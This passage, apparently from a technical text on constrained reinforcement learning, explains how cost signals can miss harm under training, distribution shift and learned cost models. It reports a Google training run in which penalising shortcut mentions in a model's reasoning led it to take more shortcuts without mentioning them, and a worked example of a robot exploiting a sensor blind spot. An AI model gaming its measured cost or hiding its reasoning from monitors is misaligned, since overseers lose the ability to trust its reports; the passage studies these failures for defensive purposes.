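The transition probabilities may change once the policy is in use. Ma and colleagues give ageing equipment and mechanical failures as examples. Suppose wear raises the probability that running fast breaks the machine from 0.5 to 0.6. The policy, which runs fast with probability 0.392, then has an expected cost of 1.75 instead of 1.5.

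The engineer can test for this before deployment by repeating the runs with different breakdown probabilities. After deployment, they can check the machine's records for a rising breakdown frequency. About 150 fast steps are enough to detect the change to 0.6 in four cases out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

The remedy is to retrain with the new probability or to plan for it from the start, as in robust constrained processes. A policy designed for a breakdown probability of 0.6 goes fast with probability 0.327. If the machine never ages, this precaution lowers the return from 64.33 to 63.70.

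### When the cost signal misses the harm

The theorems in the earlier sections limit only the cost that the agent's designers define and measure. If that cost leaves out part of the harm, a policy can satisfy every theorem and pass every test described so far while causing more harm than the limit was meant to allow.

*Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes two errors. In a specification error, a hazard is missing from the reward, the cost and the constraint. In cost underestimation, the hazard is included, but the predicted state or cost makes it look smaller than it is. More simulated runs can reveal some underestimates if the simulator records the true cost, but they cannot reveal a real hazard that was left out of the simulation.

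Errors in the cost also tend to grow during training, because training favors behavior that earns reward at a low *measured* cost. Suppose the corridor robot, again with a limit of 5, has a bumper that registers every collision at the front but only 10% of those at the side. Before training, half of its collisions are at the side, so an engineer who checks the sensor finds that it misses 45% of all collisions.

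The robot can now learn to drive fast while causing only side collisions. If it always does so, it earns the full 30 and its measured cost is 1, but its true cost is 10, twice the limit. Correcting the measured cost for the 45% error found before training would raise it only to 1.8. A curved utility does not help either, because the measured excess over 5 is zero in nearly every run.

A guarantee about the true cost needs a bound on the measurement error. If the signal never understates the cost of a step by more than δ, the true expected total is at most

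b + δ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 per step can add as much as 1 to the discounted total. The bound δ has to hold for everything the trained policy does, so a low average error on older data is not enough to establish it.

Under training pressure, a measure can stop tracking the behaviour of interest, as happened in a training run at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

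During training, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, as measured by related words. But solution features that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and not part of any production model.

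Google's run used a penalty rather than a limit on an expected total, so it was not a constrained decision problem. But a limit on the same measure would probably have had the same weakness. An adaptive multiplier would have risen while mentions of shortcuts exceeded the limit and fallen once they dropped below it, regardless of what the solutions contained. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

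The main sign of a mismeasured cost is a gap between the cost signal and an independent measure of the same harm, especially if the gap widens during training. For the corridor robot, the engineer could film some runs and count the collisions. The filmed runs must use the trained policy, because the earlier policy moved differently. The collision counts should not be used in training, or the robot may learn to collide where the camera cannot see it. If the signal misses no collisions in 300 filmed runs, it misses collisions in at most about 1% of runs.

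### Errors in a learned cost model

When people or sensors cannot score every step, developers often train a model to predict the cost. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a counterexample with one step and two actions. The safe action has a reward and a cost of 0, the unsafe action has a reward and a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 0. The cost model's training data happens to contain no unsafe events, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions.

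Suppose the multiplier update uses the real cost and adds 0.1 per cycle. After 1,000 cycles, λ has reached 100, but the predicted cost of the unsafe action is still 0. The agent therefore values that action at 1 − 100 × 0 = 1 and the safe one at 0, so its behaviour never changes. A multiplier that keeps rising while the policy stays the same is a sign that the cost model is missing some costly events. The remedy is to add those events to the model's training data. If the multiplier update also used the predicted cost, λ would stay at 0 and the training log would not show the problem.

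Even when errors in the cost estimates are unbiased, an agent that picks the action with the lowest estimate tends to underestimate the cost it will incur. Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 1, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of the ten estimates is then only 0.23 on average, although the chosen action still has a true cost of 1.

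*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimation of future cost as a key cause of constraint violations during training. Its method, MICE, corrects the critic's cost estimates, and in experiments it significantly reduced violations while keeping performance robust. These experiments concern errors in predicting a known cost signal and do not test what happens when that signal leaves out a harm.

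*TraCeS* (2025) studies a harder case, in which the agent knows neither the cost of each step nor the limit and has to learn from labels for whole runs. One baseline in its experiments estimated the cost of each step with a neural network, made a single estimate of the limit, and then solved the usual constrained problem with these estimates. Its performance was erratic. One difficulty is that each label applies to a single run, while the constraint applies to the average over runs. A tester can check a learned cost model by comparing its safety predictions with fresh human labels on runs of the trained policy, and by separately counting the unsafe runs it classifies as safe.
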